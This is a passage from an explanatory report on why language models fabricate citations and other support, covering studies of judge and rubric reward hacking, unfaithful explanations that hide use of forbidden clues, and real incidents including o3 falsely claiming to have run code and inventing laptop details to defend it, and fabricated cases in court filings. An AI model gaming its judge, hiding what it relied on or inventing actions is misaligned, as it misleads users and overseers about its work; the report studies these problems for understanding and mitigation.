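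Naboulsi later added three checkpoints to the original twelve, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as a post-trained model's would. The rate therefore doesn't fall in every base model, but the rise in post-trained models was almost the same after the additions. The exact rates are less certain. Under the checking procedure Naboulsi first registered, which accepted too many fabricated citations as real, the post-trained models' rate rose from 31.7% to 57.2%.

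A request for citations might increase fabrication simply by making answers longer, since a longer answer has room for more sources. The prompt for a long answer tested this. It produced fabrication in about 45% of the post-trained models' answers, compared with 74% for the request for citations, so length explains only part of the rise. The number of citations explains more. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being fabricated, 40% of answers with one citation would contain a fabrication, as would 64% of answers with two. When Naboulsi held the number of citations fixed in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the difference between base and post-trained models shrank considerably but did not disappear.

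The study's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi expected that if rewards had taught models to bluff, fabrication would rise most steeply on rarely cited works, where a correct citation exists but the model is unlikely to know it. Fabrication on these works rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones, but not reliably more steeply than on well-known works. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly less steep on rarely cited works than on well-known ones.

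The timing of the rise also fits poorly with an explanation based on rewards. Most of it had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers and no judge scores what it writes. The odds of fabrication were about ten times those of the base models after that stage and about 17 times after preference optimisation, and the last stage added nothing. A judge could still have influenced the models if developers used one to choose the examples, but the study cannot show whether they did.

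Naboulsi tested whether a careless reward would favour answers with more fabrication, using a simple preference model based only on surface features of the citations, such as their number, their format and whether the authors' names looked plausible. The model was trained on answers from the Tülu 3 models and then used to compare answers from the OLMo 2 base model and its final version. It preferred the final version's answers 85.8% of the time. It was rewarding the number of citations, and convincing detail added almost nothing. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 51.6%, and nearly all of those comparisons were ties.

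Naboulsi made this preference model for the study, and it was not used to train any of the checkpoints. Real judges may differ from it. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave answers lower scores when Feuer and colleagues added references to them, so it would have had the opposite effect.

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions more readily than base models, and a model that obeys a request for sources without being able to look any up will invent them, even if training never rewarded invention. To tell whether the reward or instruction-following is responsible, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models.

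### Which weaknesses a model finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems rather than citations, with a language model judge as the only source of reward. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers wanted to know which of the judge's weaknesses the model would exploit first, and whether they could predict it before training.

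Their prediction used exposure, the product of propensity and false acceptance rate. Multiplied by the number of responses in a training step, it gives the number of wrong answers of a certain type that the judge can be expected to reward:

E = N × p × a.

Suppose a training step has 256 responses, the model produces a certain pattern in 2% of them, and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time. The exposure E is then 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 rewarded responses per step. A second pattern, which the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model produces in only 1% of responses, has an exposure of about 2.3. The model should exploit the first pattern sooner, although an audit of the judge alone would rate the second as more dangerous.

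The researchers tested 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool judges. Only 19 of the model's 174,760 ordinary responses matched any of them, too few for training to reinforce, so the researchers added the patterns before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples with each pattern and varying these percentages between runs. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps and counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points.

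Across seven judges, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the one that the model produced most often came first in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and the pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first in all six.

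All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. This fits the way GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when few in its group are accepted. An accepted exploit on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. A judge's mistakes are likely to do the most damage on the questions where a model most needs an honest way to say "I don't know".

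Exposure predicted only which pattern spread first. In several runs, another pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later became dominant. The selection formula predicts this because it counts propensity only once but counts the acceptance rate again in every round.

Most of the patterns were degenerate strings, such as a lone "{" or "Thought process:". None was an invented source, but two came closer to fabricated justification. One was the sentence "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct", which reports an analysis that never took place. The other claimed that unnamed theorems could prove the answer. Four of the runs with two planted patterns used a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, as the judge, and in each of them one of these two claims spread first. The model being trained learned to claim support instead of giving an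 answer, but only after the researchers had planted such claims.

Invented citations would not need to be planted, since Naboulsi's post-trained models fabricated in about 34% of their answers even when the prompt did not mention sources. At that rate, a judge that accepted only 5% of the fabricated answers would reward more than 4 of them in a step of 256 responses. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs was 1.92, but that threshold comes from one small model on a different task, so it is at most a rough guide. High exposure is also not enough by itself. In one run, the pattern that exposure favoured failed to spread because the judge accepted it 30% of the time and the model's answers in general 26% of the time, which left the pattern almost no advantage. Invented citations would spread fastest on questions where the judge rejects nearly everything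 else, including abstentions.

Newer judges are not always safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 84.7% of the problems, but Qwen3.8-27B, from the same developer and year, accepted almost none of the strings.

### Accepted errors that did not spread

Some wrong answers earn rewards throughout training without becoming more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks, using automatic tests as the verifier. The study compared two versions of the reward and kept everything else the same. One version used the original tests, about three per task, which let some faulty programs pass. The other used about a hundred extra tests per task.

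After 400 steps, the models trained on the weaker tests did almost as well on new tasks as the others, even though they had been rewarded for some wrong programs. In the main model family, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. About 48% of the programs that passed the weaker tests but failed the extra ones were plainly wrong, and most of the remaining discrepancies came from the tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was at its long-run level from the first steps. It did not grow in two model families, and it fell in the third.

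Zhang found that the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and saw no sign that training had taught the models to exploit the tests. A likely reason is that each faulty program was a real attempt at one task, and its mistake would not pass the tests for other tasks. Egashira and colleagues saw the same difference in their experiments, where rewarding a word ruined accuracy while wrong entries in an answer key did less harm. An invented citation can go with almost any answer, so it resembles the rewarded word more than the faulty program. But no experiment here has trained a model against a judge that accepts invented citations and measured whether they spread.

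### Explanations that leave out the real reason

Researchers had seen a similar effect with human judges before they studied automated ones. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models more convincing to human evaluators but not more correct. They called this "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry, because nobody had trained the models to mislead. Naboulsi recounts that a probe that could detect deliberate sophistry in a model's internal activity did not work on the unintended kind.

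Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied what happens to a model's explanations when the judge is a reward model, which scores a response but cannot see how the generator reached it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems with a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use them. In a second task, the model had to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a named profession, and they told it not to rely on stereotypes. To test whether the model relied on the forbidden material, they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and asked again.

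The model used the forbidden material even before any reward was involved. Having the solution in the prompt raised its accuracy on the algebra problems by about 18 percentage points, but its explanations almost never mentioned the solution. The reward model could not detect this undisclosed use. It gave high scores to correct answers that did not mention the solution and lower scores to correct answers that disclosed using it.

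When the researchers sampled 16 answers and kept the one that the larger of two reward models scored highest, accuracy on the algebra problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. This is limited evidence, because a good selector should pick correct answers however the generator got them, and the advantage from having the solution in the prompt shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The pronoun results are stronger evidence. Selection raised the rate of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions of bias also rose, but by less.

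The researchers also trained the model on the reward models' preferences. They called an explanation unfaithful if it didn't mention the forbidden clue, but the answer matched the clue and changed when the clue was removed. On the pronoun task, training with the larger reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. With the smaller one, the share stayed at about 13%. On the algebra problems, the changes were small when the model gave its single most likely answer, but larger with a majority vote over 16 samples. The explanations a model learns to write therefore depend a good deal on the judge.

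To fix this, the researchers gave the reward model information that the response did not contain. If the answer changed when the clue was removed, they added a sentence to the response admitting that it had used the clue before the reward model scored it. Training on these scores cut the share of unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task from 20.8% to 10.7%. The same method did not help on the algebra problems, but a version that also checked whether the original answer was correct cut the share there from 27.2% to 23.6%. The method needs a suspect clue that someone can identify and remove, and invented citations usually don't come from such a clue.

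### Rubrics

For open questions in medicine or law, where no single final answer settles the matter, developers increasingly break the judge's task into a rubric, a checklist written for each question. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it meets:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise.

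*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response graded against a checklist can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. In a hypothetical rubric for a legal question, naming the controlling case might have a weight of 4, while six smaller criteria, such as stating the issue and summarising a holding, have a weight of 1 each. A fluent answer built on a made-up case could earn 0.6 by meeting the six smaller criteria. A reply that no relevant case could be found might meet only one of them and earn 0.1. If the judge also believed that the made-up case was the controlling one, the fabricated answer would get full marks. One alternative is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion in a group, though this still relies on the judge to recognise the critical failure.

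*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of what a model learns from a rubric is real improvement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three of these models rejected.

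With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the newly rewarded progress did not count as progress under the stronger judges. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Similarly, scores on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 with the weak verifier and then lost a quarter of their gain, but they kept improving with the stronger one.

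The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The verifier credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, only implied the required content, or addressed the right topic without making the required point. In about 17% of the cases, the answer made the main claim but omitted the rationale, contrast or qualification that the criterion asked for. Both verifiers made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

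The rubrics were a deeper problem, which the stronger verifier did not solve. After a model was trained with that verifier on medical questions, the three capable judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics. Without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

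The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true, or that penalised unwanted content, carried only 8.6%. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and the judges without rubrics were also language models with their own biases. But rewarding a model for including things, with little penalty for getting them wrong, encourages unsupported claims even if every individual verdict is correct.

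The researchers also tested a way to detect problems without an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure closely followed the three judges' rubric scores, and with the weak verifier it stopped improving at about the right time. That result is compatible with the proof by Moya and colleagues that training records cannot reveal accepted errors, because the proof rules out a guarantee, not a useful correlation. With the stronger verifier, however, the measure kept improving to the end of training even though factual correctness had declined. It can show that a model has stopped learning to satisfy a rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

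Two other projects help locate when a model begins to exploit a rubric judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger model from another family grade the same answers every 20 training steps, and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger model rejects. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge known biases to see when the reward diverges from the quality of the answers. They distinguish how easily a model discovers a bias from how much it can gain by exploiting it, which roughly matches the two factors in exposure.

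### Rewards for agreement

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of rewarding a model when its own answers agree and applies it to models that search for information over several turns. The system attempts each question several times and groups the final answers by meaning. It then rewards each turn according to how much that turn raised the probability of the attempt's final answer, and gives more weight to answers that many attempts share.

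Hu and colleagues adjust the weights by how well the retrieved text supports each answer, because the most common answer can be wrong, for instance when the search returns misleading pages. Suppose five of eight attempts reach a wrong answer with a support score of 0.2, and three reach the right answer with a score of 0.8. Agreement alone would give the wrong answer a weight of 62.5% and the right one 37.5%. Multiplying each weight by e raised to the support score and then rescaling changes them to about 48% and 52%. This puts the right answer slightly ahead, though a weaker adjustment would leave it behind.

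On seven benchmarks that required searching, the method did better than other rewards that use no answer key and came close to the average result of training with correct answers. Rewards for agreement can therefore work well where a model is usually right or has evidence. Their effect on fabrication should depend on how consistent the fabrication is. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a reward for agreement would have given no date much weight, and it could have favoured abstention if most of the attempts had been "I don't know". But it would reward GPT-4 for naming Hillier and Lieberman as authors of a book that does not exist, because GPT-4 named them every time. Agreement on a final answer also leaves the support for it unchecked, so eight attempts can give the same year for a treaty while each cites a different nonexistent book.

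### Training a model to check itself

Some training methods improve a model's self-checking, not just its ability to score well with the judge. Liu, Liang and colleagues introduced one, called RISE, in *Trust, But Verify* (2025). The model solves a mathematics problem and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program compares the answer with a key and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if there is no box. The model then sees its own solution in a new prompt and predicts the score that the program gave. It earns a second reward if the prediction is correct, and training uses both rewards.

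The researchers compared RISE with training on the problem-solving reward alone. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The last column shows what a check would score if it marked all of the RISE model's answers wrong, assuming those answers were all in the required format.

| Model | Problems solved, without RISE → with | Correct self-checks, without RISE → with | Calling every answer wrong |
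|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | about 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | about 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | about 57% |

Without the second reward, the models judged their own answers poorly. On problems from AIME, a hard competition, the smallest model solved 2.1% and got only 5.0% of its self-checks right, so it can have correctly rejected very few of its wrong answers. RISE largely corrected this tendency to approve everything. The last column makes the size of the improvement less clear, because a model that fails most problems can score well by always judging its answers wrong. On average, the smallest RISE model did no better than this strategy, but the larger ones did. Even the smallest showed some skill at checking on an easier test, where it solved 54.6% of the problems and got 75.9% of its self-checks right.

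In one example, the models had to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The 7B model trained without RISE answered 222 and "verified" it by showing that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3, which does not make it a multiple of 30. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked both the final zero and the sum of the digits. The model trained on correct answers alone could write something that looked like a check, but the RISE model had also been rewarded for checks that turned out to be right.

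Using the self-checks to weight a vote among four answers raised the 7B model's accuracy by 1.9 points and the 3B model's by only 0.2. These small gains depended on having an answer key during training.

Proofs have no final answer for a program to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model to verify them. The verifier listed the problems in a proof and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward was

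1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|.

Because this reward depended only on the score, a verifier could earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing invented flaws. The reward would then reinforce the verifier's fabricated justifications.

To discourage invented objections, the researchers trained a second verifier, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the first one's objections were real and justified its score. They trained it on critiques that mathematicians had graded, then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that an invented objection lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, and the first verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it, so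 some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the meta-verifier's ratings rather than better critiques.

The researchers then trained a generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The reward for a response in the right format was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-critique).

The next table shows the reward when the self-critique gets full marks for quality.

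| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator whose proof has failed gets 0.24 for reporting the failure and nothing for reporting success. This is a version of the credit for honesty that Kalai and colleagues found missing from most benchmarks. Its effect depends on how often the verifier accepts failed proofs. If the verifier accepts a share a of them, the average reward is a for reporting success and 0.76a + 0.24(1 − a) for reporting failure. Reporting failure gives the higher reward when a is below one half. This threshold does not depend on the two weights, which cancel out of the comparison.

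Before this training, the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Afterwards, it could usually identify the real problems in proofs it had failed to complete. By repeatedly checking and revising many candidate proofs, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, as graded by mathematicians.

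DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a judge that reads only text can become a reliable source of reward. Its judge had two advantages that a judge of legal citations would lack. Mathematicians supplied the original scores, although automatic labels replaced them in the last two rounds of training. The meta-verifier could also check an objection by rereading the disputed step of the proof, whereas rereading the brief in *Mata* would not show whether the *Varghese* case existed.

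OpenAI has tried separating the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof-of-concept method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks and, after a quarter of them, had it report whether it had complied with OpenAI's policy.

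The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and the original answer keeps whatever reward it received. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its bad behaviour. They hypothesize that a model with nothing to lose by confessing will learn to be as honest as it can. The method therefore does not remove the incentive to fabricate in the main answer, but if it works, a developer or a user can use the confession to see where to look.

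A model can confess to an invented citation only if some internal signal distinguishes invented citations from real ones. Naboulsi found some evidence of such a signal in Tülu 3 8B. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked a fabricated citation above a real one about 89% of the time, on questions it had not trained on. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The model may still be unable to report the signal, and a confession would not reveal an error that the model stores as firmly as a fact.

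Rewarding honesty also requires a verifier that can recognise an honest confession. A log of what the model did can show whether it invented an action, such as running tests, but someone or something has to look up a court case to find out whether it exists.

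## Fabricated support in systems people use

Training experiments can isolate a cause, but most of those above used small models and artificial tasks. Test reports, court filings and audits cover the systems people use. They show that fabricated support reaches judges, journals and clients, but they are much weaker evidence of why a model produced it.

### Code that o3 never ran

OpenAI gave Transluce, a non-profit research lab, access to its reasoning model o3 before releasing it in April 2025. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* describes the lab's tests. The model had no tool for running code, but when a tester asked for a large random prime number, it claimed to have generated one with a Python program and tested it. The number was not prime. When told this, o3 blamed a copying error, and later said that the real prime was lost because it had closed the program.

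To find more cases, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, talk to o3 and try to draw out false claims about running code. They then searched the transcripts with an automated analysis tool and found 71 in which o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. When questioned, o3 tended to defend such claims by inventing more details, such as the laptop's specifications.

The 71 transcripts do not show how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the questioner was looking for it. They are still unusually clear examples of invented actions, because anyone who knew that o3 had no code tool could tell that it had not run any code. By contrast, showing that the *Varghese* case did not exist required a search of court records.

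Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause. Any language model might imitate programmers who report running code, or go along with a user who assumes it can run code. Other hypotheses concern reasoning models. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a lucky guess with a false account of the method gets the same reward as honest work, and admitting that a task is impossible gets none. A model trained with tools might also keep claiming to use them after they are removed. Finally, o3 had no access to its private reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had found a number, it may have had to make up a plausible explanation. This last hypothesis does more to explain why o3 defended its claim than why it first made it, since o3 still had its reasoning when it wrote the first reply.

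In Transluce's comparisons, OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. Training rewards could explain the difference, but the models also differ in many other ways. As with Naboulsi's results on citations, testing this explanation would require a controlled change to the reward, and more transcripts would not help. Court filings likewise can prove that an invented case reached a judge, but not that a verifier's reward led the model to invent it.

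### More answers, right and wrong

Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini describes training with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. It also gives results, reproduced by Willison, on PersonQA, an internal test of factual accuracy. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting both published rates from 100%, assuming both are shares of all the questions.

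| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Most of the remainder are probably abstentions. If so, o3 answered many questions that the older o1 would have declined, and most of the additional answers were wrong. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, which produces more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones, but said that understanding the cause would take further research.

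Whether o3 was an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. o3 ranks first if only correct answers count. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, as Kalai and colleagues propose for a 50% confidence threshold, o1 scores 31 points per hundred questions, o3 scores 26 and o4-mini scores −12.

Willison noted that OpenAI did not seem to have shared more details of the test, and doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% deserved the headlines it got. The figures are from April 2025, so they are a baseline for later models, not an estimate of how often those models hallucinate, and they don't cover invented actions. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that research by itself and others had shown that models can hallucinate, hack their rewards or be dishonest, and that a model's final output can look correct even when the model has taken a shortcut.

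### The State Farm filings

In *Mata*, ChatGPT told a lawyer that it had double-checked a case. In a Los Angeles lawsuit whose faulty filings came to light in 2026, a lawyer seems to have assumed, without being told so by the model, that a check was taking place.

Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga was suing her insurer, State Farm, and others over repairs to her home after a fire. Her lawyer, Eric Khodadian, found that State Farm's motions relied on cases, quotations and holdings that did not exist, and raised this at a court conference on 7 August. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, Jacquelene Robinson, the lawyer who had used AI to prepare the motions, then confirmed that eight filings contained seven citations of nonexistent cases. The filings also contained some wrong case titles, and quotations that did not appear in the cases she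 had cited.

Robinson had used an AI tool called Irys. She wrote that she had wrongly believed it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription, and that the service "performed an internal cite check". Her co-counsel Kenneth Katel, who led the trial team, wrote that he had not known she was using AI. He accepted full responsibility for the filings.

This is good evidence of what the filings contained, because the lawyer who prepared them admitted the errors. It is weaker evidence of what she believed, because, like Schwartz, she was explaining herself to a court that could punish her, and mistakenly believing there had been a check sounds better than not having thought about one. Still, a lawyer who sees a well-formatted citation in a professional research product could reasonably expect the product to have looked the case up. CalMatters does not report that Irys claimed to have checked anything,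 so if Robinson's account is true, a user can rely on a check that the model never claimed to have made.

Neither lawyer caught the errors before filing. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 31 March 2026, more than four months before Khodadian raised it in court. His client's case depended on the motions, so he had reason to look up what they cited, and he found the errors.

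According to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, the judge ordered the lawyer who filed the motions to pay $999.99. If the sanction had been one cent higher, state law would have required a notice to the State Bar of California. A count of such cases based on mandatory notices to the bar would therefore omit this one.

### What the court trackers count

The best-known count of such cases is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025 because there was little data on the problem. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker by the barrister Matthew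 Lee reached 100 entries in October. In February 2025, Lee had known of only two or three British cases.

These counts cover what courts noticed and wrote down. Charlotin includes decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, and some where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. An invented case enters the database only if someone files it, the other side or the court notices it, a judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is strongest in the United States because court information is easier to get there.

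Suppose that 10,000 filings contain an invented case. Opponents and judges notice 20% of them, half of those lead to a written decision, and the tracker finds 80% of the decisions, so the database gains 800 cases. If better models then halved the number of such filings while more suspicious courts noticed 40% of them, the database would gain 800 cases again and would not show the improvement.

The count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, particularly since lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose and courts were no less watchful, the number of invented cases per use must have fallen.

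But lawyers may also be checking more. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules in late May to make filers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Such rules could keep invented cases out of court even if models produced as many as before. The fourth-quarter figure is even less informative. Charlotin had logged 117 cases by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Such a sudden drop probably reflects, at least partly, decisions he had not yet found.

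The errors may also be becoming harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February opinion in which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A database lookup does not catch these, so a shift towards them from invented cases could lower the count even if the amount of fabricated support stayed the same.

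Trackers also don't show who makes the most mistakes. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares are not comparative error rates, which would require knowing how many filings each group made with AI. The tracker also includes suspected and disputed cases, and its total counts research entries, so two entries may concern the same judgment.

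Charlotin has concluded that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right, since even several times as many cases would be a tiny share of all court filings. But to judge the models, we would need to know what share of filings prepared with AI contain hallucinations, and nobody knows how many filings are prepared that way.

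Checking every citation in a large body of documents avoids relying on someone to notice the fabricated ones. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from four large repositories. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals' publication processes caught only a fraction of them.

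It is harder to prove that a language model wrote any one of these references. The evidence is their timing and their higher rates in fields that took up AI quickly and in papers whose wording resembles AI-assisted writing. The false references also tended to credit scholars who were already prominent. This kind of audit misses misgrounded citations, so it understates how much false support the papers contain.

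### Research tools with a database behind them

Robinson's filings might still have contained errors if Irys had been connected to a legal database, as she believed it was. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. The tools gave false or misgrounded answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* identifies them as products of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. CalMatters reported that the researchers found a couple of companies had "overstated" their tools' ability to guarantee hallucination-free citations.

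The law firm's alert also warns that one in five citations from these tools may be fabricated, which misreads the result. The rate is per query, and it includes answers with misgrounded citations of real cases. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions with five citations each, and 20 of the answers contain one misgrounded citation. The error rate is 20% by query but 4% by citation, and none of the cited cases has to be invented. The distinction may matter little to a client, since a lawyer who relies on a misgrounded citation can still lose the argument.

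The alert also gives error rates of 58% to 88% for general-purpose models on legal queries. The gap suggests that retrieval helps, but it does not measure how much, because error rates can also depend on the model, the questions and the definition of an error.

Magesh and colleagues' tests are now old, and the newer evidence is mixed. LePhantomCite, a benchmark from Princeton CITP, measures how well AI systems verify legal citations. Models are getting better at this when they can work as agents, searching for sources over several steps, but they still make too many errors for a task where a single false citation can lead to sanctions. Lack of access to legal materials also limits what such an agent can do for someone without a lawyer.

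Princeton CITP also found that free and low-cost models probably hallucinate no less on legal questions than before. This complicates Charlotin's explanation for the falling count. Most of the people in his database had no lawyer, and many presumably used free tools. If those tools have not improved, the decline would have to come from people switching to better ones, checking more of what they file, or making errors that courts are less likely to notice.

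Stronger models have different weaknesses. Hicks describes a test in which Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, had models write legal briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions courts had since set aside, conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. The cases they cited were real. Such a brief would score perfectly on a measure that counted only nonexistent cases, and a judge model might also give it full marks because its citations are genuine.

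### Confident answers that are out of date

Outside law and science, few people check a chatbot's answers. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing leading chatbots by asking them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. People scored the answers on five criteria, including accuracy, consistency, and whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty and credited good sources.

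In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the misinformation central to some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave old information as current, or failed to recognise that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave a single answer on matters where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. The models were also inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

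These are mostly confident errors rather than invented sources, and the benchmark's 22 questions are too few to establish a general error rate. The daily repetition is still useful, because a user who asks once cannot tell that the answer might be different tomorrow. Repetition can expose unstable answers, but it is less likely to expose outdated ones, which a model may give every day because its training data strongly supported them.

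An outdated answer may come from a genuine source that was accurate when written, and an answer that wrongly applies an England-only rule elsewhere may come from an official page about England. Confirming that the page exists and contains the claim would not reveal either mistake. The checker would also have to compare the page's date and the places it covers with what the user asked.

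## Checking answers against documents and databases

A source-based check can test four things about a citation: whether the work exists, whether it contains the words attributed to it, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is reliable. The clerk who searched the Eleventh Circuit's records for *Varghese* only had to find out whether the case existed.

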